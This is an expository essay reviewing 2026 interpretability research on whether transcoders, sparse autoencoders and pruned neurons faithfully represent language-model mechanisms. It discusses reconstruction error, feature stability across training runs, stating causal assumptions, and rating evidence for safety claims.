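Setting most of a network's neurons to zero, freezing its attention, or adding a trained matrix after every MLP produces a different network. In Gemma 3 4B, this matrix, the correction W, has about 6.5 million entries per layer, all learned from data to imitate the original network. A pruned network with this correction is a surrogate by the definition used for transcoders.

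How well a pruned network approximates the original depends on how many neurons are kept. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many small MLPs (the experts) and uses only a few of them for any token. When Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a blog post by inneratom-ai (2026), points out that Tigges and colleagues did not prune one expert that is active on every token. The post applies the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model must keep to stay within that limit falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grow, but the number rises about twentyfold. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, must keep nearly 290,000 neurons for a single token.

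Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons because their circuit has to preserve just one preference between two verb forms, with everything else held at its average, whereas the 290,000 have to preserve the model's predictions on ordinary text. A safety claim about one known behaviour might need a few hundred neurons, but a claim that nothing dangerous is going on would need far more than anyone can read. A small rise in average loss would not rule out dangerous behaviour, since a rare behaviour hardly affects the average.

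Pruned neurons have an advantage over error nodes because they are still in the network. Researchers can put a pruned neuron back into the analysis and examine its weights and the texts that activate it, whereas they can do little about an error node except train a better transcoder.

Neurons also exist only in the MLPs, and attention and the residual stream have no comparable units. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks that networks near full capacity probably pack many concepts into the residual stream, even if their neurons are free of superposition. Neuron graphs that freeze attention have the same limitation as Haiku's graphs, which couldn't show how the model recognized 1945 as the right answer.

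Even with the right units, researchers can misread the connections between them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still regard neurons as polysemantic, but their main point would apply to a perfect set of features too. All the units communicate through a residual stream with limited room, so two units can have a large weight between them that is useless or harmful to the network. Someone reading the weights might mistake that connection for part of a mechanism. RelP avoids some of these errors by measuring influence on a particular prompt, but the result describes only that prompt.

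### Concepts that neurons miss

Transcoders are clearly better at some very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and found the single unit in the first six layers that best detected each pair. They then checked whether the text that most activated that unit contained the pair.

| Model | Units | Top text contains the word pair |
|---|---|---|
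| Gemma 3 4B | Transcoder features | 75.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Features of a specially trained transcoder | 21.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Features of an ordinary top-k transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B (mixture of experts) | Neurons in the routed experts | 20.1% |

The 75.6% comes from one transcoder, and the ordinary transcoder for Qwen did hardly better than neurons. Still, no dense model's neurons came close to 75.6%. The neurons do contain the information, since a classifier using eight of them detected the pairs almost as well as one using eight features. But it is spread over several neurons, so a person checking them one at a time would not find it. Many dangerous topics are probably as specific as a word pair, so this is a serious weakness for anyone searching a network for such topics.

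Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the network represents the pairs as units or whether the transcoder assembled them. They found a similar case with the Russian word for "red". Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons to translate it, while the transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons into a cleaner "red". A transcoder can evidently be more readable than the network because it reorganizes what the network does. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, building each feature from a few neurons that tend to be active together. These features steered models better than SAE features did, and researchers can trace them to particular neurons, but the groups still come from a trained approximation.

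At 10 to 100 active units per token, graphs built from Google's transcoders for Gemma also had higher replacement scores than graphs built from the same number of neurons, but graphs from transcoders that keep only the k largest features did not. So the neurons' lower KL divergence doesn't mean a neuron graph will account for more of a given answer.

### Which mismatches remain

Researchers who study neurons know that the units exist in the network, which they can't assume with a surrogate. If they switch off a "say a capital" neuron and the model stops naming capitals, the evidence about that neuron on that prompt is direct, and a rater has no reason to lower it for indirectness. Evidence for a whole circuit is less indirect with neurons than with transcoders, but tracing and pruning both still use an approximation, so the rating should depend on how much of the circuit the researchers tested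 in the original network.

Studying the network's own neurons does nothing to close the gap between the prompts that researchers study and the ones that matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies to Goodfire that the field set out to explain unexpected behaviour in situations nobody had planned for. Descriptions of neurons and features both come from the texts that someone happened to run through the model.

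Neurons help when the deployed network differs from the one researchers first studied. A transcoder may need retraining after the network changes, but researchers can compare a neuron directly with the same neuron before the change. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, did this with open models that researchers had trained further to have hidden behaviours, and the comparison helped an auditor find those behaviours. As detectors of harmful text, neurons beat keyword search but were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Direct evidence about a neuron can still be weak evidence about harm, because the neuron may respond to only part of what researchers want to detect.

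## The view that authors should state their assumptions instead of subtracting levels

If a rater takes one level off a finding because it came from a transcoder, readers learn that something may be wrong, but not what. The transcoder's features may not exist in the original model, or the important step may lie in the part of the computation that the transcoder failed to reproduce. Researchers would need different experiments to check each possibility. If the authors instead list the assumptions behind the finding, other people can test them one at a time.

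Three position papers from 2026 recommend such lists, or something close to them. None argues against GRADE, and one cites it as a precedent, so the argument against levels goes further than the papers do.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) shows how much a single discount can hide. Lindsey and colleagues had found that they could change the rhyme Haiku was planning only by intervening at the line break. Jacopin split this finding into the claims that the intervention works at only one position, that this position is the line break, and that features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line. Jacopin then tested these three claims on seven combinations of small open models, cross-layer transcoders and rhymes. The intervention worked at a single position each time, but that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word.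 None of the tests supported the other two claims. In one test, which used no transcoder, Jacopin copied the model's whole state at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 at baseline.

This doesn't refute the finding about Haiku, because the open models are far smaller and may not plan rhymes, and Jacopin had to find the features by a different method. But a model that picks its rhyme at the last moment would also pass the test of the first claim, so the evidence for planning depends on the two claims that didn't replicate in the open models. Readers couldn't learn which claims the evidence depends on from a rating of "one level down".

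### Identification assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow their proposal from econometrics. Evidence identifies a quantity if, given some assumptions, only one value fits the evidence. For example, an economist who compares people who took a training course with people who didn't may have to assume that nothing unmeasured affects both whether people enrol and what they later earn. Economists are expected to state such assumptions so that readers can dispute them.

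A small example shows why interpretability needs assumptions too. Say a network's activations have two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, and h₂ is zero in all the data. The output could then be

h₁ + t · h₂

for any number t, because the last term is always zero. A surrogate could learn any value of t without increasing its reconstruction error. But if someone adds 1 to h₂, the output changes by t, and nothing in the data reveals what t is. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves a general result of this kind. If the observed activations leave some directions unexplored and an intervention moves the network along them, the same observations can fit every possible value of a gradient-based measure of the intervention's effect.

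Lin and Liu list four assumptions behind causal claims about SAE features:

- The SAE recovers the network's own features and not some other way of dividing up the activations.
- The features don't break down into simpler ones.
- Each feature represents a single concept.
- The SAE captures every feature that matters causally.

Proponents of this view cite 2025 experiments by Leask and colleagues as evidence against the first two assumptions. About a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one, and features of larger SAEs broke down into combinations of features from smaller ones. Successful steering doesn't settle whether either assumption holds, because a feature can affect the output even if the network divides its activations differently.

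To see how often authors state such assumptions, Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers, including two by Anthropic on SAEs and the transcoder paper by Dunefsky and colleagues. One person coded each paper on four dimensions:

| Dimension | Results for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Causal claim in the abstract | 0 explicit with a stated basis, 2 explicit without one, 8 implicit |
| Identification assumptions in the main text | 0 in a section of their own, 6 partly discussed, 4 not stated |
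| Test that could show the claim to be false | 0 with a test, 3 with a partial one, 7 with none |
| Validation score used in place of assumptions | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

The last row covers what Lin and Liu regard as the main mistake, reporting a good score for something like faithfulness as if it showed that the proposed mechanism is the cause. They coded the transcoder paper as making this mistake and having no test that could prove it wrong, but they credited it with discussing some of its assumptions, which they did not do for the two SAE papers.

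A second audit, of 30 papers with two coders, also found no section on identification assumptions. But the coders saw only abstracts and details such as the venue, so they would have missed any such section in the main text. They agreed on how much a paper disclosed only 57% of the time. The two audits are decent evidence that authors seldom state these assumptions prominently, but only weak evidence about anything more exact.

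Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what strategy identifies it. In the main text, authors should number the assumptions, give the evidence for each, test them or say what would count against them, and explain how the conclusions change if they fail. Authors who make no causal claims would be exempt. These lists could become boilerplate, and Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should learn to tell a substantive list from a perfunctory one. That takes judgement, which critics would also object to in GRADE's levels.

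### The causal ladder

A list of assumptions is only useful if it is clear what the authors claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims with the causal ladder of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation. Their running example is a model that sometimes refuses requests. If h is some internal representation and y is whether the model refuses, the ladder has three rungs:

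- **Association.** Does h predict refusal? Researchers compare p(y | h) with p(y), which requires only observation.
- **Intervention.** Does changing h change how often the model refuses? They compare p(y | do(h = h′)) with p(y), where "do" means that they set h themselves.
- **Counterfactual.** On a particular prompt where the model complied, would it have refused if h had been different?

Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. A low SAE training loss, for instance, belongs on the bottom rung. Joshi and colleagues point out that if an autoencoder has encoder r and decoder q, one can scramble its features with any invertible function a and unscramble them in the decoder:

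q(a(a⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x))

The reconstruction is identical, but the features are different. The sparsity penalty excludes many of these alternatives without guaranteeing that only one remains.

Joshi and colleagues are stricter about the top rung. They hold that copying activations from one run into another doesn't answer a counterfactual question unless researchers also have a model of what stays fixed. That seems too strict for a network that researchers can rerun exactly. If they keep the prompt and random seed and change only h, they see what the network would have done. It is harder to know whether h is a variable the network uses, and for a transcoder feature the answer depends on the surrogate.

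In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main classification under human oversight. Of the 185 claims that received a score, 53.5% were worded too strongly for their methods, 41.1% by one rung and 12.4% by two. In a typical case, researchers show that an intervention changes a behaviour and then write that they have found "the circuit" for it. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims whose only fault was a definite article or a conventional verb, the total fell to 47%.

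The uncertainty is larger than those two figures suggest. When seven language models repeated the classification with the same instructions, the share of overstated claims ranged from 34% to 66%. The paper also classifies the common verb "encodes" inconsistently, putting it on the counterfactual rung in the pilot's instructions and on the association rung in a checklist for authors. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured wording, not whether the findings are true. Several groups replicated the findings of one of the papers with overstated wording.

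Their gap of one or two rungs resembles GRADE's deductions of one or two levels, but authors can close it by running a stronger test or making a weaker claim.

### Tracing a claim back to its assumptions

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop auditing guidelines together on a public platform and keep revising them. They also propose software that links each claim to the assumptions, experiments and individual plots it depends on. If someone shows that an assumption is false, the software would mark the claim as dubious and alert the people following it.

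They illustrate an audit with an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions of patients. The auditors find the data and interventions sound and can reproduce the main plots. But the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors use the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, several components that had looked important have almost no effect or the opposite effect. The central claim fails, and the auditors know which part of the study to repeat, whereas an average over all the checks would have made the study look quite good.

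Lan and colleagues would still use scores. They suggest combining the evidence for a claim into a number between 0 and 1, which people would then verify, and they sketch letter grades for claims that a circuit contains no unnecessary parts. They also cite GRADE as evidence that common standards can work. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a proposal for machine learning in other sciences, is closer to a plain list. It would have authors attach a "mechanism card" to each explanation, stating what they assume about the mechanism and the measurements.

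### The assumptions behind one transcoder finding

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used transcoders to study how the open model Qwen-3 14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is". The model writes "an", the correct article for "accountant". In the attribution graph, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is" and activate other features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the model has already selected "accountant" before it writes the article, and that this selection determines the article.

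They tested this by intervening on such features across many prompts. Setting the features to zero made the correct "an" less likely. On prompts where a model had failed, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help.

To get from the graph to a conclusion about Qwen, one needs at least four assumptions:

| Assumption | How to check it | What is lost if it is false |
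|---|---|---|
| The "accountant" features exist in the original network | Train the transcoder again and see if they recur; look for matching neurons | The description of the mechanism, though the features' directions would still affect the output |
| The transcoders' errors don't carry the effect | Measure how much of the influence on "an" starts at error nodes | The claim that this path is the main cause |
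| Freezing attention is harmless | Repeat the interventions with attention free to change | Any step that depends on where the network attends |
| The transcoders were trained on similar inputs | Compare their errors on these prompts with their errors on training text | Confidence in the whole graph |

The interventions only partly support the first assumption. They show that the directions affect Qwen's output, but not that Qwen uses each one as a unit. They don't establish the second assumption, because a feature can influence the choice of article even if the errors influence it more. In the graphs, the planning features carry only a small share of the influence on the output. Hanna and Ameisen think that much of the rest comes from features that promote "a" and "an" equally. This is plausible, but confirming it would require counting the error nodes separately.

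Hanna and Ameisen state the third assumption themselves. Freezing attention probably does little harm to the step from "accountant" to "an", since that step starts and ends at the same token. Freezing matters more for how Qwen got from "financial records" to "accountant", because attention has to bring that information forward from earlier tokens.

They also considered two explanations unrelated to transcoder quality. The first is that the "accountant" features promote the word "an" directly, without any planning. When they froze the other features to isolate this direct effect, the interventions became much weaker. The second is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. But they found similar features when a model had to choose "is" or "are" before a number, where a single long word is much less likely. Subtracting a level because the evidence came from a transcoder would not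 have led them to either test.

### Why a decision-maker may still want a rating

A defender of GRADE could reply that somebody has to decide whether to deploy the network, and that a list of assumptions leaves them the hardest part of the judgement, which is estimating how likely it is that all the assumptions are true. Suppose each of the four has a 90% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A reader who finds each one fairly safe could easily be more confident than that. The assumptions are probably not independent, since a transcoder trained on the wrong texts will tend to have larger errors too, so the real chance may be between 66% and 90%.

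GRADE also requires raters to give a written reason for each level they subtract, so readers see more than a bare number. But the reasons can be vague. For example, "Rated down because the evidence comes from a transcoder" doesn't help researchers decide what to test next.

The two approaches are compatible if authors state their assumptions and raters use them to justify the levels they subtract. Raters could first use the causal ladder to check how each claim is worded. "These features can make Qwen write 'an'" and "Qwen plans its next word" need separate ratings, and an overstated claim may need rewording more than a lower rating. Raters could then let the weakest important assumption limit the rating, as Brozek and colleagues do with a model's inputs. They would have the information they need for this if authors explained what changes when an assumption fails, as Lin and Liu ask. If someone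 later tests the assumption and it holds, raters can restore the level they subtracted for it.

A list of assumptions includes only those that somebody thought of, a weakness that a general deduction doesn't share. Before Olah's note on transcoders, for instance, a careful author might well have left out mechanistic faithfulness. Until researchers have more experience of how surrogates fail, this is a reason to discount the evidence somewhat even when every listed assumption has passed its test.

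## Whether a low reconstruction error shows that a surrogate is close enough

The pruned neurons predicted a network's outputs better than transcoders did, even though they reconstructed its activations worse, which is evidence against basing a discount on reconstruction error alone. Most papers that introduce a surrogate report this error, so a rater could save time by converting it into a discount instead of judging each assumption separately. For example, the rater could take off nothing if the error is below 5%, one level if it is below 20% and two levels otherwise. None of the researchers discussed here proposes such a scale.

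### Errors of equal size

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures the length of the error vectors but not their direction. In 2024, Gurnee tested whether the direction matters by comparing the effect of replacing a language model's activation with its SAE reconstruction to the effect of moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. As Engels, Smith and Tegmark summarize in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gurnee found the SAE's errors "pathological" because they raised the model's loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors did, depending on the layer.

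Random errors may be an unusually harmless baseline, because activation space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and a random step probably changes little that the later layers use. But a rater would still be too optimistic to assume that an SAE's error is as harmless as random noise of the same size.

Engels and colleagues then found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. So one can tell fairly well in advance how badly an SAE will do on a given token. Larger SAEs also had high errors in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones, so the average error can fall as SAEs grow while the error in those contexts stays high. Someone making a safety claim about unusual prompts, such as the scrambled request for malware that Haiku refused, needs to know the error on those prompts, not just the average over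 ordinary text.

### When one direction holds most of the variance

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a more basic problem with the score. In many language models, a few "massive activations" are far larger than all the others. They occur in a few dimensions and at a few tokens, often the first one, and can be almost the same whatever the text. Early MLPs produce them, and they make later layers attend to those tokens. Because they are so large, most of the variance in the middle layers lies along a single direction, the first principal component. Its share of the variance, w, was between about 70% and 99.9% in the networks they tested.

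To see what this does to the FVU, split each error vector into a part along the dominant direction and a part perpendicular to it. The squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. The total FVU is therefore an average of two scores, weighted by variance:

FVU = w × FVU(along) + (1 − w) × FVU(outside)

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly. In these experiments it contributed less than 0.3% of the total error, so the first term nearly vanishes:

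FVU ≈ (1 − w) × FVU(outside)

FVU(outside) ≈ FVU ÷ (1 − w)

If a paper reports that an SAE explains 99% of the variance, and w is 97%, the SAE leaves a third (0.01 ÷ 0.03) of the remaining 3% unexplained.

Qwen-2.5-7B is the extreme case. There w is 99.888% and the SAE's FVU is 0.037%, so the SAE explains 99.96% of the variance. Dividing 0.00037 by 0.00112 gives 0.33, and a direct measurement also gave 33.0%. The total score understates the error outside the dominant direction about 890 times. Here are six of the networks:

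| Network | Share of the dominant direction (w) | Total FVU | FVU outside that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

The first four SAEs would pass a 1% cut-off and both Gemma SAEs would fail it. But three of the four that pass fit worse outside the dominant direction than either Gemma SAE.

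These SAEs are small, with only four times as many features as the activations have dimensions, and larger ones would leave less unexplained. But the size of the understatement wouldn't change much as long as the SAE reconstructs the dominant direction accurately, because 1 ÷ (1 − w) depends on the network and the layer.

A surrogate should get some credit for reproducing the dominant direction, because the network depends on those huge values. But that direction hardly varies with the content of the text, so it can't contain much of what a safety claim is about.

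Reporting the error outside the dominant direction fixes the worst of this problem, but the errors still can't be compared directly across networks. Of nine networks, Pythia-70M had the lowest error outside the dominant direction, at 11.3%, and its loss rose by 0.18 when Delisle and Tan put the SAE's reconstruction into the network. Gemma-2-9B had nearly twice the error, but its loss rose by only 0.08.

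Among SAEs that other groups have released, the understatement varies widely. The error outside the dominant direction was typically 2.1 times the total error in Gemma Scope 2, a Google collection, and only 1.02 to 1.05 times in three others. The ratio depends heavily on how the activations are prepared. OpenAI rescales each token's activation before passing it to its GPT-2 SAEs. For the same SAE, the ratio was 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones. In Qwen Scope, leaving out about the largest 0.8% of activations lowered the ratio from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03. So before comparing two scores, a rater has to find out which activations the researchers measured and whether they rescaled them.

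Delisle and Tan studied SAEs on the residual stream and didn't test transcoders for single MLPs. The formula would also apply to a transcoder if one direction dominated the MLP's output. The early MLPs that write the massive activations are the obvious place to check.

### Features that change from one training run to the next

A low reconstruction error would be stronger evidence if only one set of features could achieve it. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from Llama-3-8B with different random starting values. According to Delisle and Tan, the SAEs shared only 30% of their features. Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders had a similar problem.

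SAEs can have nearly the same reconstruction error and still learn different features. Delisle and Tan trained five SAEs on GPT-2. The SAEs' errors outside the dominant direction were almost identical, at 13.9% with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points. On average, only 46% of features recurred in another run, where recurring means that the two decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes a more extreme case. When SAEs are trained with little compute, the reconstruction error can appear to have settled while the similarity between runs is within 1.5% of a random baseline.

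Delisle and Tan cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the spaces spanned by groups of features largely recur even when single features don't, and that the stable features carry most of the signal that matters for prediction. If so, we can be fairly confident in a claim that some information is present in the activations, but not in a claim about a particular feature.

In networks with a strongly dominant direction, the features that mattered most to the network were less likely than others to recur in another run. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 failed to recur, compared with about 27 expected for 50 features picked at random.

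The explanation is that an SAE can rebuild a single direction from many different sets of features. Let v be the dominant direction, u any direction perpendicular to it, and t any number. Then an activation of size a along v can be written as

a·v = (a/2)(v + t·u) + (a/2)(v − t·u)

The two features on the right cancel along u and add up along v. Since u and t are arbitrary, each training run can settle on different ones. Setting one of the two features to zero removes half of the activation along v and leaves the other feature's u part uncancelled, so that part enters the network. The loss rises and the feature looks important, though neither feature corresponds to anything the network represents along u. Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside the dominant direction. In four networks, that alone caused 88% to 100% of the damage.

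The number 47 depends on how the features are ranked. When the researchers replaced a feature's activations with other typical nonzero values instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred. Leaving the first token out of the ranking raised the original figure to 70%. In Pythia-1.4B, however, only 27.5% of the top features recurred even with typical nonzero values. Researchers often use such rankings to choose features for a circuit, so an artifact of the surrogate can become central to the explanation, with an ablation result to support it.

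Delisle and Tan propose subtracting the dominant direction from the activations before training the SAE and adding it back to the SAE's output. In the affected networks, this correction raised the share of top-50 features that recur from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In GPT-2, the share rose from 5.5% to 73%. The error outside the dominant direction fell from 33% to 22% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than a twentieth in the other networks. Across all features, the share that recurs hardly changed in most networks and stayed between 44% and 68%. The correction therefore changes which features look important but does much less to reduce the general instability that Paulo and Belrose found. For an existing SAE, researchers can instead leave out of the ranking any feature that points partly along the dominant direction, which worked about as well for the top 50 and needs no retraining.

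Some networks and surrogates hardly need the correction. Without it, 87% of the top features recurred in Gemma-2-2B and 92% in Gemma-2-9B, although the total score still understated the remaining error by factors of 4.5 and 3.3. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top features recurred. SAEs with the plain sparsity penalty, which grows with the size of each activation, were also stable in every network. Tilted features like the two above need larger activations to produce the same result, so the penalty is lower for a feature that points straight along v.

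The most direct evidence on a cut-off comes from adding such a penalty to the top-k SAEs for GPT-2. The penalty raised the share of top features that recur from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the total FVU stayed at 0.48% and the error outside the dominant direction stayed at 13.9%. A discount based on reconstruction error would therefore be the same for SAEs with and without the penalty.

A rater could not use recurrence as the score instead, either. With a very strong penalty in Pythia-1.4B, 93% of all features recurred, but the SAE left 54% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. A feature can also recur because every run makes the same mistake. The memorized feature in Olah's toy network would probably recur in every run because the sparsity penalty favors it.

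Delisle and Tan also tested whether the features found with the better ranking are useful for changing a network's behaviour. They chose five features from the top 50 and changed them to make a network prefer "are" to "is", or the reverse. An edit counted as a success only if a matching edit for a noun that wasn't the subject did not change the verb. With the original ranking, the edits never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With the dominant direction removed before training, they worked in 7%, 38% and 2% of cases, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B they worked about 64% of the time either way. So even with this correction, a feature that recurs and matters to the loss may be little help in changing a particular behaviour.

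### Scores from other surrogates in 2026

The scores reported for transcoders differ even more in what they measure. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and test it on two small language models. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) train CLTs for CLIP, a network that classifies images by comparing them with text. The table lists their results alongside those from Haiku, the study of agent memory and the image generator in *DifFRACT*.

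| Surrogate | Score | Value | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT for Haiku | Normalized error | 21.7% | Average over layers |
| CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | Variance unexplained | about 20–30% | MLP outputs |
| CLT for CLIP | Variance unexplained | 9% | All tokens of small photographs |
| Transcoders for the image half of a generator | Variance unexplained | 4–30% | One MLP at a time |
| Transcoders for the text half | Variance unexplained | 0.1–1.1% | One MLP at a time, mostly on padding |
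| Transcoders for Qwen-3 0.6B | Top-1 agreement | 98.7% | One token in each of 150 prompts |

The highest score, 98.7%, measures replacement and comes from an easy test. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* compares the two models on 50 prompts for each of three tasks, so 98.7% means they agreed on 148 of 150 prompts. The larger models with 97.3% agreed on 146. Each prompt ends partway through a fixed output format, which leaves few plausible next tokens, and in one task the model chooses among only four commands. The 50% agreement for the research network 18L came from harder tokens, so comparing the two percentages gives almost no evidence about which surrogate is better. It is also unclear from the paper's description of the test whether the replacement model kept its error terms. If it did, a near-perfect match would be automatic.

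In the image generator, reconstruction errors for text are low because the generator pads every prompt to 512 tokens, so most of the activations behind the text score come from padding. The text MLPs also change their input less than the image MLPs do, which makes them easier to imitate. *DifFRACT* reports that features account for 84% of what the text graphs explain and error nodes for 3.5%, compared with 46% and 30% in the image graphs. The lower reconstruction error for text is consistent with the smaller share for error nodes, but the text graphs predicted the effects of ablations less accurately than the image graphs did.

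The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the work on two other image generators. They replaced 32 MLPs in each and compared the encoded picture with the original's:

| Generator | Similarity of the encoded picture (cosine) | Median rank correlation with ablations |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell] | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| FLUX.1[dev] | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| SD3.5-medium | 0.92 | 0.57 |

The graphs for SD3.5-medium predicted ablations worst, even though its transcoders had the lowest reconstruction errors for images, at 1% to 6%. A low reconstruction error for images therefore doesn't show that a graph is accurate. This doesn't prove that better reconstruction makes graphs worse, because the three generators differ in many ways and the graphs for the first one explain a different set of features. SD3.5-medium's transcoders for images also use several times as many active features per token,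 which makes a low error easier to reach.

The same surrogate's reconstruction error can do more or less harm depending on how much of the network the surrogate replaces. The CLT for CLIP leaves about 9% of the variance unexplained. When Chatzoudis and colleagues used it in place of every MLP for all tokens, accuracy on a standard set of photographs fell from 61.7% to 51.1%. Accuracy was 62.1% when they used it only in the last five layers, and 61.7% when they replaced every MLP but only for the summary token that CLIP uses to classify the picture. Errors in early layers affect the layers after them, so an error cut-off that is strict enough for replacing a few late layers may be far too lenient for replacing the whole network.

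Draye and colleagues report several scores for surrogates of one pair of language models, and the scores give different estimates of how good the surrogates are. The cross-layer transcoders explain 70% to 80% of the variance, with a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95, so a reader could describe the missing part as 30% or as 5%. The library can also compress stored activations to save disk space, which introduces an error of 12.5% before the transcoder adds any. A score that compared the transcoder's output with the compressed copies would leave that error out. The researchers tried to train for the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable, so training still minimizes reconstruction error.

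### Using the score in a rating

A high reconstruction error is more informative than a low one. If a surrogate fails to rebuild a third of the variance outside the dominant direction, nobody should use it to argue that a network has no dangerous mechanism. A low error is much weaker evidence that a mechanism exists as described. For instance, Korznikov and colleagues' transcoder had a tiny error, but its features were far from the true ones.

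The score is most useful for comparing surrogates of the same layer in the same network, on the same text and with a similar number of active features. It would be more useful if researchers also reported the error outside the dominant direction, the error on the kind of prompt their claim concerns, and w. All three take little compute once the surrogate exists.

Interpretability researchers could in principle validate a cut-off for reconstruction error, much as the osteoporosis researchers validated bone density. They would train many surrogates of one kind, measure the error of each, and test how often the findings hold up under interventions on the original network. They might find a level of error below which most findings hold up, or they might find that the relationship is too weak to use, as the three image generators give some reason to suspect. Without such a study, a rater can reasonably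 use a high error to justify a larger discount, but shouldn't use a low error to remove the discount from a claim about mechanism.

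## Whether matching outputs show matching mechanisms

The local replacement model behind an attribution graph matches the original model exactly on its own prompt. As with the addition prompt, the error terms guarantee this match whatever the surrogate has learned, so the match doesn't answer the doubts about reconstruction scores.

### Exact agreement at one point

Take a single MLP. Let M(x) be its output, S(x) the surrogate's output and p the input that the MLP receives on the prompt. The local version of the surrogate is

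L(x) = S(x) + [M(p) − S(p)]

where the bracket is the error term, a constant. At x = p the two S(p) terms cancel, so L(p) equals M(p) whatever S is. Now change the input by δ:

L(p + δ) − L(p) = S(p + δ) − S(p)

The error term has dropped out, and the response depends only on the surrogate. To compare mechanisms, researchers therefore have to change something and see how each model responds.

The function x² at x = 3 gives a concrete version of Ameisen and colleagues' comparison with a Taylor approximation:

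| Model | At 3 | At 3.1 | At 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² itself | 9 | 9.61 | 16 |
| Taylor approximation, 9 + 6(x − 3) | 9 | 9.6 | 15 |
| Surrogate 2x, with an error term of 3 | 9 | 9.2 | 11 |
| Surrogate that always outputs 0, with an error term of 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

All four agree at 3. Comparing the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation makes the model look better than it is, because a Taylor approximation has the right slope by construction and so stays accurate nearby. The slope of a local replacement model depends on what its transcoders learned, and in Gemma 3 4B the slopes of one transcoder and its MLP had a similarity of only about 0.3.

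Šekrst and Geld write that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) counts as faithful if its outputs match the original model's. That is a little unfair to Ameisen and colleagues, who also compared how the surrogate as a whole and the original model respond to changes.

### Perturbing both models

They ran this test on 18L, their small research network. They froze the attention patterns in both the original and the local replacement model, then changed the activations at a single token by adding a feature's encoder vector, adding a vector in a random direction, or changing a feature in an earlier layer. At every later layer, they measured each model's response by subtracting its normal activations from its perturbed ones, then compared the two responses.

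One layer after the change, the surrogate's and the original's responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which is an angle of about 37 degrees, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the squared length of the original's response, these figures are consistent with a surrogate response that is roughly the right size but points somewhat the wrong way, because two vectors of equal length at that angle have an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. On the same scale, a model that predicted no response at all would have an error of 1.

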